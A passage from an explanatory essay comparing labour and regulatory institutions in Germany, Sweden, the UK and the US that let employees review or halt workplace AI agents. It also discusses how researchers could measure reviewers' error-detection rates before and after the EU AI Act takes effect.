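Germany gives employees the strongest formal power to stop an agent, through the works council's rights of consent. These rights protect employees but not suppliers, and they exist only where employees have elected a council.

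**Sweden** relies on unions. Its Co-determination Act of 1976 requires an employer with a collective agreement to negotiate with the union before deciding on an important change to the business, and a new agent that alters many jobs would probably count. If they disagree, the union can take the matter to national negotiations, but the employer has the final say. A 1982 Development Agreement between employers and the main private-sector unions also covers technical change. Collective agreements cover about nine in ten Swedish employees, so a far larger share of employees have someone to negotiate for them than in Germany, though those negotiators have less power to refuse a change.

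Swedish safety law contains a better model for a stop button. If work puts employees in immediate and serious danger and the employer doesn't act, a safety representative can halt it until the Work Environment Authority decides whether it may continue. The representative isn't liable for what the stoppage costs. This is close to what Anna needs, because she wouldn't be liable for a false alarm. But a wrong payment doesn't endanger anyone's life or health, so she would need her employer or union to agree to a similar rule.

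**The United Kingdom** has no German-style works councils and is outside the AI Act, although British firms that sell AI systems in the EU can still fall under the Act. Employees in firms with at least 50 staff can ask for arrangements to inform and consult them, but management can go ahead after hearing their views. British financial regulation does have a version of the named owner. Under the Senior Managers Regime, banks must assign important responsibilities to named executives, whom the regulator can penalise if they failed to take reasonable steps. These executives have a personal reason to ask how many errors the reviewers catch, but they also have a reason to build a file proving that they took reasonable steps, which can lead to very different work.

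**The United States** gives Anna the least protection. In almost every state, an employer can dismiss her for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including pausing the payments agent too often. About one in ten American employees belongs to a union. Federal labour law does protect employees who complain together about their working conditions, so Anna is safer protesting about workload with a colleague than alone.

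Yet American law may provide the best outside check on Anna's job. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting each year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test these controls, which could well include Anna's approval of supplier payments. The Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

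The auditor's test can still be weak. Suppose the auditor rechecks 25 of the 961 payments that Anna approved in the earlier example, ten of which were wrong. The chance of picking at least one of the ten is only about 23%. If the auditor only confirms that each payment carries her approval, the test will find none of them. The test still has one advantage over any works council or trade union, because someone from outside looks at the payments themselves.

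### Do stronger institutions produce better review?

If the claim were simply true, Germany and Sweden should have higher detection rates than Britain and the United States. Nobody can say whether they do, because the available comparisons measure other things and no published survey appears to compare detection rates between countries.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, ran the largest survey of algorithmic management, meaning software that wholly or partly takes over managers' work of assigning, monitoring and evaluating tasks. According to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), the survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan. The OECD's own report, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), found that about 90% of firms in the United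 States used at least one such tool, compared with about 80% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Managers' concerns included unclear accountability and tools whose reasoning they couldn't easily follow.

These figures measure how common the tools are, not how well Japanese managers check the ones they use. Low use could mean that the managers are careful, but they could also be waiting for better software or have less need for it.

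Low adoption can make bad review look good. In a hypothetical example, two countries have 1,000 firms each, and every payments agent makes 20 errors a week. In the first country, 100 firms use an agent and reviewers catch 30% of errors, so 1,400 errors are missed each week. In the second, 300 firms use one and reviewers catch 60%, so 2,400 are missed. Judged by incident counts, the first country would look better, although its reviewers catch half as large a share of errors. Counts of official complaints would also mislead, because a country that opens an accessible complaints office will record more of them.

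Institutions could help, for example when a regulator asks questions that management would rather avoid. But a legal duty improves review only as far as someone checks that the review works. Otherwise, it may mostly produce paperwork. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea", as if they could stop worrying about the AI's work once a person looks it over.

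New York City's hiring law shows how little a duty can achieve when firms decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators look for these audits at 391 employers, and they found them at 18. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can publish nothing if it concludes that its managers still make the real decision. Some of the other 373 may not have used such tools. An outsider can't tell which employers broke the law, which were exempt and which had a manager approve whatever the tool recommended. The study concerned bias audits, but other duties that depend on human involvement have the same weakness.

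Even if someone measured detection rates in every country, comparing them wouldn't show why they differ. Germany and the United States have different laws, industries, firm sizes and training, and any of these could explain a gap. A multinational could remove some of these differences by running the same planted-error test on the same agent in all its subsidiaries, much as Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen compared subsidiaries to isolate the effect of trust. But it would still have only a few countries to compare.

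The AI Act's start date offers a better opportunity. From 2 December 2027, its oversight duties will cover new recruitment agents but not ordinary payments agents, often inside the same firm. Researchers could measure reviewers' detection rates for both before and after that date, then calculate:

effect of the duties = change for recruitment agents − change for payments agents

If detection rose from 40% to 55% for recruitment and from 45% to 50% for payments, the duties would seem to have added 10 percentage points. That estimate would be too high if firms complied by moving their best reviewers from payments to recruitment, and too low if many recruitment agents were exempt because they were already on the market. The Platform Work Directive allows a second test because Italy, Slovakia and Estonia have adopted its rules before most of their neighbours. Both tests require detection rates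 from before the rules take effect, so researchers have about a year to persuade firms to start planting errors for recruitment agents.
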